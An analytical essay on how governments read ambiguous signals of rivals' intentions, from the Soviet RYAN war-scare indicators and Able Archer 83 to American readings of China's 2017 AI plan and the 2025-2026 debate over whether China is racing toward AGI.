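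The list of indicators had grown to 292 entries by the time the Soviet bloc's intelligence services settled it in 1986. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, describes entries for unusually full parking lots, officials who all left a dinner at once, museums that closed to evacuate their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock. KGB stations had to pass on alarming information even when they doubted it, according to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. In 1990 the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called the result a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which anxious leaders asked for more reports and became more anxious when they read them.

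The Soviet leaders' fears had some basis, though. American warships had been sailing close to Soviet waters and launching planes that flew toward Soviet airspace and turned back at the last minute. In the spring of 1983, during an exercise with 40 ships, Navy planes made a mock bombing run over a Soviet military site on a Pacific island. According to an American intelligence agency's own history, which the Archive quotes, such flights were meant to "induce paranoia." On September 1 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. The KGB's head of foreign intelligence said afterwards that everything had pointed to a spy plane.

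### Able Archer 83

From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO staffs practiced the move from conventional to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Some American aircrews taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads, according to the National Security Archive.

The February directive had predicted that a real attack would come disguised as maneuvers, partly because the Soviets assumed their enemy would act as they did. Soviet war plans often used exercises as cover, and in 1968 the Soviet Union had moved troops into Czechoslovakia that way. Gordievsky later said that on November 8 or 9 Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases. Some Soviet air and missile units raised their readiness. Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, noticed this and feared war, but he told American forces not to raise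 their own readiness.

How close the two sides came to war is still in dispute. The Archive argues that the danger was real. Its documents support Gordievsky's account of RYAN and include a warning from the Soviet defense minister, published eight days after the exercise, that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to tell from a real deployment. Viktor Yesin, an officer in the Soviet missile forces, recalled that his unit and others went on "combat alert" and that their most senior commanders watched the exercise constantly. But the Archive concedes there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch.

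Miles thinks there was no war scare. He argues that RYAN in 1983 was still a research project on using computers in intelligence, and that nobody would have gone to war based on its results. East German and Czechoslovak military intelligence calmly described Able Archer as an exercise much like those of earlier years. The Soviet alert ended on November 9, just as the exercise reached the nuclear stage that might have hidden an attack. When the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, next met on November 15, it discussed only domestic matters. Miles also quotes Yesin as saying that Soviet commanders knew NATO was not planning a nuclear strike, which is compatible with the alert Yesin described to the Archive. The claim that Able Archer nearly caused a war rests mostly on Gordievsky's account, and no one has found the telegram he described.

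Miles has the better case about the events of November 1983. His evidence has gaps, since the KGB's archives remain closed and he relies partly on what retired officers said decades later, but the other side has produced no evidence that Soviet leaders considered striking first. He does less to dispel the worry about warning lists, because RYAN seems to have done little harm that November partly due to how few professionals believed in it. Markus Wolf, the head of East Germany's foreign intelligence, called it a "burdensome waste of time."

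The Soviet side also had far better indicators than full parking lots. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet officers listened every hour to the test signal on the channels NATO would use to release nuclear weapons, and they believed they would recognize a real order. NATO could hardly attack without such an order, so the absence of one was strongly reassuring. Nobody has found a comparable indicator for AI, a step a government must take to start a crash program and would have no other reason to take.

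American officials had good intelligence and plenty of time, but they couldn't agree on whether the indicators showed genuine Soviet fear. In March 1984, Reagan asked his ambassador whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or whether it was all propaganda. The National Security Archive thinks it was both. That May, the American intelligence agencies concluded that Moscow did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. In June, the CIA's director sent Reagan a memorandum about "a rather stunning array of indicators" that suggested otherwise, and Reagan called the events "really scary." In 1990, the Advisory Board sided with the more worried view.

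### A watchboard for Chinese AI

In *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes a prototype "watchboard" for tracking China's progress toward general AI. The project is much more sensible than RYAN. The team uses public sources, publishes its method, and hopes good data will prevent overreaction. As an example of the hype it wants to avoid, it gives the "missile gap" of the 1950s and 1960s, an imaginary Soviet lead.

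The team began with about 30 Chinese organizations and built a database of researchers, institutions, papers and conference talks. Software searches this database, the news, and a large collection of scholarly papers for terms in Chinese and English, and alerts the analysts when it finds them. The team expects to use 100 to 200 terms. Some are specific, such as "intelligence explosion." Others, such as "common sense" and "imagination," surely appear in much research unrelated to AGI.

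Two further lists of indicators for analysts to look for include bigger budgets, new buildings, seminars on AGI and the "disappearance" of important researchers. They also include AI safety research, although a government worried about losing control of AI would fund that too. Neither list includes evidence against a crash program, such as a cancelled project or a funding cut.

Hannas and colleagues tested their method on Xiamen University, where an earlier AGI project had ended in 2011. In 2021 they found a new AI institute there, 93 papers written jointly with the technology company Tencent, and a dean of humanities who had supplied slides on the definition of AGI for a conference. They acknowledge that the joint papers show only collaboration and that they found no "hot" AGI program. They call this "likely a distinction without a difference" because they think the university was moving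 back toward AGI research anyway. But the distinction matters a great deal to anyone worried about a crash program. Many of the clues also share a cause, since a university that opens a large AI institute will naturally publish more AI papers and gain more industry partners.

The watchboard could not distinguish a dedicated AGI program from a university doing a lot of AI research, and it was not really designed to. Hannas and colleagues point out that the usual Chinese term for "general AI" covers any pursuit of more broadly capable systems, whether or not they reach human level. They chose to track that broader goal and concede that progress toward it is hard to evaluate objectively. An official who knew only the English term "AGI" could mistake their alerts for evidence of a crash program.

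The team also acknowledged missing signs of AI development in Wuhan. One university department there had published the second-most AI papers of any Chinese organization in 2020, and a local brain-research project had won a grant of more than $10 million, in a field where the average was under $120,000. The team had seen the grant but treated it as an outlier. It also overlooked the opening of a large AI computing center in May 2021, though the opening was no secret. In July, a state research institute announced a general AI project that would run on the center's machines. The case supports the concern that Americans sometimes see too little of China's AI work. A better watchboard would probably have detected the growing capability in Wuhan, but it would not have shown what the government wanted it for.

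The team also gives a practical reason to start with China, which is that projects about China attract the most attention and are more likely to get funding. This incentive is a milder version of the pressure on KGB officers. It doesn't make the team's findings wrong, but an analyst whose budget depends on interest in Chinese AGI will not be eager to report finding nothing.

### Would a faster race be less confusing?

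Because these indicators are so hard to read, it might help to shorten the time governments have to rely on them, as Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House collection. She calls the years before AGI the "pre-AGI zone" and thinks they are more dangerous than its arrival, because neither side knows what the other has built or would do with it. She compares them with the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She proposes developing AGI quickly and fairly openly. She hopes governments could then use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or a new weapon, and so make fewer mistakes.

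Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can see enough of each other's test results and computing power to follow progress. She accepts that secret, half-finished systems could make the confusion worse, and that a state might lose out by opening up while its rival stayed closed. She thinks governments could reduce these risks by tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring data centers' energy use.

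Racing to get through the dangerous period gives governments fewer chances to misread each other, but it can also raise the risk of disaster each year. A state that races will build more data centers, buy more chips and tell its researchers to keep quiet, and its rival will correctly take these as signs of a crash program. If there is a 2% chance of a disastrous misreading each year, the risk is about 33% over 20 years and about 10% over five. If racing raises the chance of disaster to 8% a year, five years of it are about as dangerous as 20 years at the slower pace.

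In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger. He says companies under pressure from competitors are already cutting corners on safety and security, and countries will be tempted to do the same with more at stake. He also expects that by the end of 2027, computers will do almost all economically valuable work done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, the period of uncertainty that Kreps wants to shorten is already short.

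Kreps's argument seems to depend mostly on openness. A slow approach to AGI would also be less confusing if each government could follow the other's progress, and a fast one would leave them less time to correct a mistake if neither could. The collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure makes openness less likely. The argument also assumes that the ambiguous period has a recognizable end. If AGI arrives gradually, as CNAS thinks it might, the two governments could still be arguing about whether either has a crash program after both have AGI.

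## How Washington read China's 2017 AI plan

The best-known indicator of China's AI ambitions, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, was public from the start. The State Council, China's cabinet, released it on July 20, 2017, and an English translation was publicly available by August 1. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race with China to 2017 and this plan.

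### What the plan contains

Four China specialists produced the plan's English version, *Full Translation* (2017), for DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy. The plan's main targets are for 2020, 2025 and 2030.

| Year | Technical target | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced levels | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
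| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications world-leading; China the world's "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

These sums are the size of the industry the planners hoped for, though a reader could mistake them for a budget. Bloomberg's *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017) described the 2025 figure as annual output, worth about $59 billion at the time.

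Most of the plan is about civilian uses of AI in farming, hospitals, courts, traffic and elderly care. It openly lists China's weaknesses, including a lack of major original results, top researchers and high-end chips. Some of it is sinister, such as the aim of using AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help keep society stable.

One of the plan's six groups of tasks concerns military-civilian integration, part of the policy usually called military-civil fusion. The plan calls for AI to support command decisions, war simulations and defense equipment, and for civilian researchers to join major defense projects. It also calls for defense technology to move into civilian use, and lists national defense among the fields where AI should be in wide use by 2025.

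The plan's passages on safety are longer than its military ones. It called for China to have its first ethical norms for AI by 2020, and its first AI laws and an ability to assess and control AI's dangers by 2025. It also called for holding designers accountable for their systems, punishing abuse of data, and working with other countries to study "robot alienation", which seems to mean robots turning against people.

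The English translation never uses the term "artificial general intelligence," although there was later a dispute over how to translate the Chinese term. The nearest passage calls for combined human-machine systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels." It appears in a long list of research topics that includes cheaper sensors and quantum computing. The plan doesn't set a date for human-level AI or create a project to build it, though an analyst looking for evidence of a crash program could quote the passage.

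### From Beijing to the provinces

The State Council, China's cabinet, opens *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) with a notice telling every province and ministry to "carefully implement" it. China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, classes the plan as government policy. It isn't a statute, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law. Officials had more reason to take it seriously, because it provides for annual assessments of their progress and a new office in the Ministry of Science and Technology to promote the work.

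The plan sets no total budget and directs officials to use existing funds and attract private money. Drawing on four trips to China, Allen (2019) judged in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* that national and local spending was undisclosed but "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars." At least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan, or about $14.7 billion.

Ministries and local governments turned the general goals into specific ones. In December 2017 the industry ministry issued a three-year action plan, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) notes included concrete metrics. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how provinces and cities then wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and offered subsidies, each hoping to become a national hub. It also reports that the many existing government venture capital funds turned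 toward AI and could invest in inland regions that private investors avoided.

The big technology companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had their own reasons to invest in AI and didn't need the plan's encouragement. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, point out that Chinese firms had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. Chinese startups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, but the plan can't explain all of that increase because it came out more than halfway through 2017.

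The AI parks built across China were therefore partly the result of a competition between mayors, though the central government had started it.

### AlphaGo and the White House reports

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game played in China for thousands of years. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's best player, in China, where the authorities blocked live video of the match at the last minute. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the New York Times, in *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030*, that the event was a sort of "Sputnik moment" for China and opened the way for new funding. Sputnik was the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into the space race.

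The State Council finished its plan on July 8, about six weeks after Ke Jie lost to AlphaGo, so his defeat is very unlikely to have started the process. AlphaGo's 2016 match is the likelier trigger. Several months after that match, according to Allen, a publication from the Chinese military's joint operations command center argued that AlphaGo had shown AI's "enormous potential" in combat command.

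The other American influence was a set of three reports on AI that the Obama administration published in late 2016. They recommended more long-term research funding, more trained specialists and attention to AI's risks. *China Is Using America’s Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an essay in Foreign Policy, found the same items in the Chinese plan, down to many specific details. *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent* (Metz, 2018) quotes Elsa Kania, one of the plan's translators, as saying that the American reports were "seemingly the impetus" for it.

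"Impetus" may be too strong a word. Chinese ministries had issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, translated by CSET as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, months before the White House reports. The American reports probably did more to shape the 2017 plan than to interest China in AI in the first place.

The Americans had been looking at China too. The World Economic Forum's *The US used to be the world leader in this key area* (2016) reported on a White House document that counted about 350 papers published by Chinese researchers in 2015 on deep learning, the main method behind modern AI, and about 260 by Americans. The document called for more American spending. Beijing's plan then borrowed from Washington's reports, and Washington would soon read that plan.

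### How "world-leading" became "dominate"

On July 23, three days after the plan's release, Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017) ran an item headlined "China declares AI war with U.S." The New York Times reported that China wanted to put AI into guided missiles. That may well have been true, but the translated plan doesn't mention missiles.

The plan's translators were calmer. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers wrote that the plan was "not a moonshot" and looked more like a list for Santa Claus, with some phrases included only to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy. He thought it would be a mistake to see the plan merely as a "ploy for world domination," since its drafters were mostly worried about problems at home, such as the cost of health care in an aging country.

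The version of the plan that caught on in Washington came from Eric Schmidt, then chairman of both Google's parent company and the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. In a speech on November 1, 2017, he said that China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. "The government said that," he added (*Google Exec*, 2017).

The Chinese government had said something close to the first part. For 2025, however, it hoped that *some* Chinese technologies would be world-leading, a much weaker goal than being better than the United States. The DigiChina translation uses "dominant" and "dominated" only to describe the role of the market. Years later, Schmidt told CBS News that China's aim was to lead the world "and indeed dominate in some translations."

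Schmidt was right that the plan was a bid for first place, since many countries can be leaders in AI but only one can be the world's primary center for it. The plan also contains the phrase "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology," which sounds worse in English to readers who don't know how often Chinese officials talk this way. But Schmidt's word "dominate" added the idea of power over everyone else. His summary also left out the plan's admission of China's weaknesses, its ethics rules and its promise of international cooperation.

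The claim changed again in the Washington Examiner's *Google*, which reported the same speech and said that China's *military* planned to dominate AI.

The Sputnik comparison had first described China's shock at AlphaGo, but Americans also began applying it to their own country. By early November, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was calling for a response from the highest levels of the American government, like the one after Sputnik. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt and Bob Work* (2017) gave the headline as "Our AI 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now." The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* called Chinese dominance of AI "not only credible but likely" without a massive change in American policy.

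### The Pentagon and the National Security Commission

The Pentagon was already interested in AI when the plan came out. Three months earlier, in April 2017, it had set up Project Maven to analyze drone video with AI, and according to the Foreign Policy essay, it hoped AI would preserve American military superiority. The plan gave people who wanted more of this work a good argument. In June 2018 the Pentagon created a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread AI through the armed forces. In 2019, according to Transformer, Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to help.

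Congress heard similar warnings, often from executives with interests of their own. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could make American firms fall behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a military contractor, later told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI.

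Congress also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which worked from 2019 to 2021 with Schmidt as chairman and Work as vice chairman. Its final report warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." According to Transformer, the commission wanted five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was later among the officials behind the October 2022 chip controls.

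The commission had much more evidence than one Chinese document. Still, the two men who had raised the alarm in November 2017 now led the official inquiry into whether it was justified. Someone who read both Schmidt's speech and the commission's report could easily take them for two independent assessments.

### Was the alarm justified?

Allen thought in 2019 that American commentary on Chinese AI was far from the facts. Others objected to the attention given to a single document. MacroPolo's *How China’s Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) argued that progress in AI would come mainly from private companies and, to a lesser extent, universities. A report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute treated it as a misconception that the plan was China's entire AI strategy. Triolo and his fellow translator Graham Webster thought the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence,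 was using AI to stay relevant.

But Allen also thought the ambition was real. In October 2018 Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI, a format reserved for high-priority subjects, and said China must be in the "front ranks" of AI research and control the core technologies itself. Early in 2018 the military had set up two research centers for AI and unmanned systems, and each soon had more than 100 researchers. Chinese officials told Allen they feared an AI arms race, and he thought they might be sincere, even though their government was taking part in one. Kania, who had worked on the same translation as Creemers, wrote that the plan was too detailed and well funded to be only rhetoric.

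Both judgments pass the likelihood-ratio test from the previous section. A government that didn't care about AI would have been very unlikely to write this plan, so the plan was strong evidence of serious ambition, including military ambition. It was much weaker evidence of a bid for domination, because the Obama administration had just published much the same list. It was almost no evidence of a crash program for AGI. According to Singer and Sheehan, Chinese leaders at the time understood AI mainly through particular uses, such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition.

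Americans alarmed by the plan were right about how hard China would try to advance in AI, but they mistook a broad industrial policy for a single-minded campaign against the United States. Both judgments shaped a good deal of US policy.

### The targets in 2026

At first China seemed to have met the target for 2020. Its companies led the world in facial recognition, it published more AI research than any other country, and many in the Communist Party believed the country had largely caught up. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made it obvious that China had fallen behind in the kind of AI that now mattered most. Singer and Sheehan date its return to the frontier to DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025.

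The 2025 target was modest enough that China can fairly claim to have met it. Some of its AI applications lead the world, especially in factories. According to CFR's *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than all other countries combined, and its industry ministry estimated that over 60% of large manufacturers would be using AI in some form by the end of 2025. China also has its first AI regulations, covering recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, though Singer and Sheehan think the early ones had more to do with the party's control of information than with safety. China did miss the target in Schmidt's version of the timeline, which had it "better than us" by 2025.

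The industry-size targets are harder to judge, since the plan doesn't define "core" or "related" industries. *China's next five-year bet*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, raises the same problem with Beijing's newer AI plans and asks how anyone will know if they have worked.

China could still reach first place by 2030. Some Americans attribute its recent progress to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of someone else's. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that distillation didn't fully explain the progress and that Chinese labs were making genuine innovations. High-end chips, which the plan listed among China's weaknesses in 2017, remain a problem, and the US government has been trying to worsen it since October 2022.

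## How American analysts read China's AGI intentions in 2025 and 2026

The American argument over the 2017 plan was about how badly China wanted to lead in AI. By 2025 analysts were asking a narrower question, whether the Chinese government was hurrying to build AGI. In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson explains why the answer matters to people in the AI industry. They often tell him that the United States should slow down before it builds something it can't control, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't. Many who defend American strategy this way first admit they are not China experts.

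Some analysts think Beijing mainly wants to deploy AI across the economy and isn't racing to build AGI. Others think it already is, or soon will be. Both groups use the slang "AGI-pilled" for people who are convinced that AGI is only years away and worth enormous bets.

### The case that Beijing wants deployment

The main evidence for the deployment reading is AI+, a government program to use AI in science, industry, public services and many other areas. The government announced it in 2024 and issued detailed guidance in August 2025. According to The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026), the program aims to integrate AI into 90% of the economy by 2030.

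In *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), Kyle Chan points out that AI+ does not directly mention AGI and closely resembles Internet+, a 2015 program to spread internet use. He writes that nobody "won" the internet, and he thinks Chinese officials see AI in much the same way. He accuses Washington of mirror-imaging, or assuming that China must be racing because the United States is.

Chan also finds little sign that people in China think second place would be permanent. At a meeting on AGI in Beijing in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical approach once someone else has shown that it works. If Chinese leaders agree with Yao, they have much less to fear from holding back while a rival races, and they would need a stronger suspicion that a rival is racing before they started racing too.

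In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the researcher Kristy Loke found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent. They also saw no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-style project. In their view, the real race is between American companies, which use fear of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

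The funding gap also suggests that China is not racing to build AGI. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, written in early 2025, an imaginary believer and skeptic debate whether China is racing, and the skeptic wins. He notes that a Chinese ministry's "AGI" funding round aimed at data centers with just 1,024 chips each, and that the ministry grouped AGI with the Metaverse. Alibaba had promised about $52 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon alone had spent $77.8 billion in 2024. The gap has remained very large. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the announced AI spending of the four biggest American cloud companies at $650 billion for 2026.

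Analysts who believe China is pursuing AGI reply that it would build bigger clusters if American export controls hadn't deprived it of chips. Skeptics answer that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among many small and often idle data centers. That scattering is good evidence against a crash program, which would surely have concentrated some of the chips. It is weaker evidence about what Chinese labs want, because the labs didn't decide where most of the chips went. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that local governments built data centers to hit their own targets, often without regard for demand.

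### The case that the race is on

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model more cost-effective than similar American ones. The release upset stock markets around the world, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Within weeks DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both the premier and Xi Jinping. A Chinese investor who had called believers in AGI "delusional" said DeepSeek was almost making him a believer.

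Americans learned a good deal from R1 about what Chinese engineers could do, but much less about what the Chinese government wanted. The little evidence it gave of the government's intentions was rather reassuring. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, writes that neither government had any significant idea of DeepSeek's innovations before it became famous. If he is right, R1 was not the product of a state plan. Even so, Zilan Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many Americans are still living in the "DeepSeek shock" and worry that China has some secret advantage that the benchmarks miss, a worry that no benchmark result can settle.

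Chinese lab founders say openly that they want AGI. "Our destination is AGI," Liang said in 2024, using the English abbreviation. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years." In the fall of 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the industry now regarded human-level AI as a certainty, and that AI would go on to become a superintelligence able to improve itself. Founders in both countries have investors to impress, but Chinese founders have made so many of these statements that it is hard to argue that only Americans are interested in AGI.

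In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, made the boldest claim about the government itself. Its paper *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that frontier research and deployment are two halves of one strategy, in which deployment brings in money and political support that help sustain the pursuit of AGI. As evidence, it cites state laboratories such as the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city and the science ministry, and an AGI software center that the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up in 2024.

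Some of Jamestown's other evidence is thin, such as an AI competition in Inner Mongolia that drew 120 companies. It also counts texts that don't mention AGI, arguing that a 2018 speech by Xi "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used." An analyst can't learn anything from a speech that would count as evidence whether or not it mentioned AGI. The article also translates one phrase from Xi's April 2025 remarks on AI in two ways, as "seize the decisive opportunity" and as the weaker "gaining the upper hand."

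Chan also cites the Beijing institute, but as evidence that the government isn't hiding a race, since a secret program would be unlikely to have "general artificial intelligence" in its name. Both arguments are reasonable, so the institute's existence does little to settle which is right.

### What 通用人工智能 means

Much of the dispute is about one Chinese phrase, 通用人工智能, which literally means "general-purpose artificial intelligence." People use it both for versatile AI and for AGI in the American sense.

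The phrase appears once in the 2017 plan, in a line about mathematical models and theories. Jamestown reads this as the start of official interest in AGI. Qian thinks readers at the time could safely take the phrase to mean general-purpose AI. That seems right, since AI systems in 2017 were mostly built for single tasks and versatility was an ambitious enough goal.

In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo called for the development of general AI (通用人工智能). An article in the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, later explained that the term meant the opposite of specialized AI, which can only do particular tasks. Chan and ChinaTalk's skeptic both take this as a sign that the leaders had something modest in mind. But the passage Chan quotes also calls general AI "strong AI" and describes it as drawing inferences the way people do and solving new problems creatively.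 That is fairly close to AGI as CNAS defines it, though it isn't superintelligence.

The phrase came back in March 2026 in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets China's priorities through 2030. After encouraging several kinds of AI research, the planners called for exploring paths toward 通用人工智能. In the next sentence, they called for developing "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型), the kind of AI behind chatbots, alongside models for particular industries. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian argues that because the planners listed the two separately, 通用人工智能 can no longer be just another name for general-purpose models. China also already had plenty of those models, so there would have been little need to explore paths toward them.

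Qian's argument rules out the most modest translation, but the planners may still have wanted AI more versatile than today's without meaning AI as capable as a person. In the DigiChina collection, the writer Johanna Costigan still translates the phrase as "general-purpose AI." Beijing's city government had used nearly the same words in 2023, when it called for "exploring new paths" toward 通用人工智能. Either the national government had adopted the city's ambition by 2026, or officials were reusing a stock phrase.

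In the plan's passage on AGI, the verb "explore" matters about as much as the noun. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* interprets it as a hedge by officials who aren't yet convinced that ever-larger models are the only way to more general AI. It also calls the passage the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, which is true only if the 2017 line meant something other than AGI. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) finds that much of the plan's language on AI comes almost word for word from AI+. Costigan notes that the government's 2026 work report, which covers a single year, didn't mention AGI.

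Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the five-year plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued." But a post on the forum LessWrong was headlined *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, and complained that the planners had given the most important invention in history less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. A commenter replied that the phrase it took to mean AGI had been in Chinese plans since 2017 and probably didn't mean AGI.

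A government with a crash program might well include such a sentence, but so might one that wanted to keep its options open. If the first would include it 90% of the time and the second 60% of the time, an analyst who had put the chance of a crash program at 10% should raise it to about 14%.

### Listening for the wrong words

Qian thinks Western analysts make a more basic mistake. They search Chinese speeches and documents for mentions of AGI and of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Many leading American labs expect to reach AGI this way, mainly by automating programming and then research. But Chinese researchers often have a different kind of AI system in mind, and they don't always use the American terms when they do similar work.

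A common Chinese picture of AGI includes a physical body. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai (Zhipu), describes building a brain that understands language and images and then giving it hands and feet. The system would predict what will happen, act, observe the result and adjust itself. Several of China's best-known scientists also think that AI has to act in the physical world before it can match human intelligence. Others don't, and DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in robots. Z.ai itself still puts AI programmers at the center of its work.

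This vision suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips. Qian thinks necessity, government priorities and sincere belief have probably all shaped it, and that American labs have also settled on a theory of AGI that favors what they have most of. The Chinese route is also much slower, since a robot can't practice in a warehouse as fast as a program can rewrite code. So an American who sees "AGI" in a Chinese plan and imagines a software system about to improve rapidly is probably reading too much into it.

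Analysts who look for mentions of recursive self-improvement can also miss relevant work. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, described a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records straight back into training. The lab called this a "self-evolving closed loop" and said the system had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as a purely commercial company, said AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither organization mentioned recursive self-improvement, and the institute presented its work as a contribution to AI+.

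Both claims come from the organizations themselves, and neither shows AI doing research unaided. Someone still had to decide what MiniMax's software should do, and a hundred new designs may include very few good ones. Qian concedes that automating programming is useful to a company regardless of its views on AGI. AI-written code is therefore weak evidence that a lab is racing toward AGI, though it may be a good measure of how fast the lab could move if it decided to race.

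The claim that Chinese labs have no reason to use the American terms is too strong, since MiniMax's founder has compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's retreat in the 1930s. But Qian is right about the larger danger. An analyst who counted mentions of recursive self-improvement would have missed the Shanghai system, and might then have mistaken a later change in vocabulary for a sudden change in policy.

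Her account also weakens the most popular evidence for the deployment reading. She says state-backed labs justify AGI research by presenting it as part of AI+, and academics write reports on what AGI could do for manufacturing. The government probably supports robots because it expects a labor shortage, while some of the scientists it funds hope the robots will lead to AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* likewise describes how exposing AI to real-world problems in that city supports China's progress toward general AI. Money spent on deployment may therefore also fund work on AGI. Jamestown agrees, but it sees this as a plan from the top. Qian, who calls the leadership "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled," thinks scientists are selling their ideas to it.

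Qian's evidence for this upward influence is suggestive. In April 2025, a professor who thinks AGI will have to act in the physical and social world briefed the Politburo at a session Xi chaired. The following year's plan listed robots, AI agents and swarms of agents, much as Chinese scientists had when describing the path to AGI. But officials may simply have read the same technology news as everyone else.

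### What Chinese leaders and lab heads said in late 2026

Chinese lab heads began to use the American vocabulary in the second half of 2026. In July, Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint (2026). In September, 35 Chinese researchers published an outline of five levels of self-improving AI (The Rundown AI, *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors*, 2026). *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026) reported in November that Tang considers recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI.

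jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, adds that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea." The author's impression is that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. This fits what Graylin heard in Shanghai in July. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, he writes that Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Wu's speech for Alibaba is an obvious exception.

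New Chinese models were changing minds too. In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on one index of model intelligence, though newer models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September. An article in The Wire China called Kimi K3 and a recent Z.ai model another "shock" for people who had concluded from Beijing's interest in deployment that Chinese labs weren't working at the frontier.

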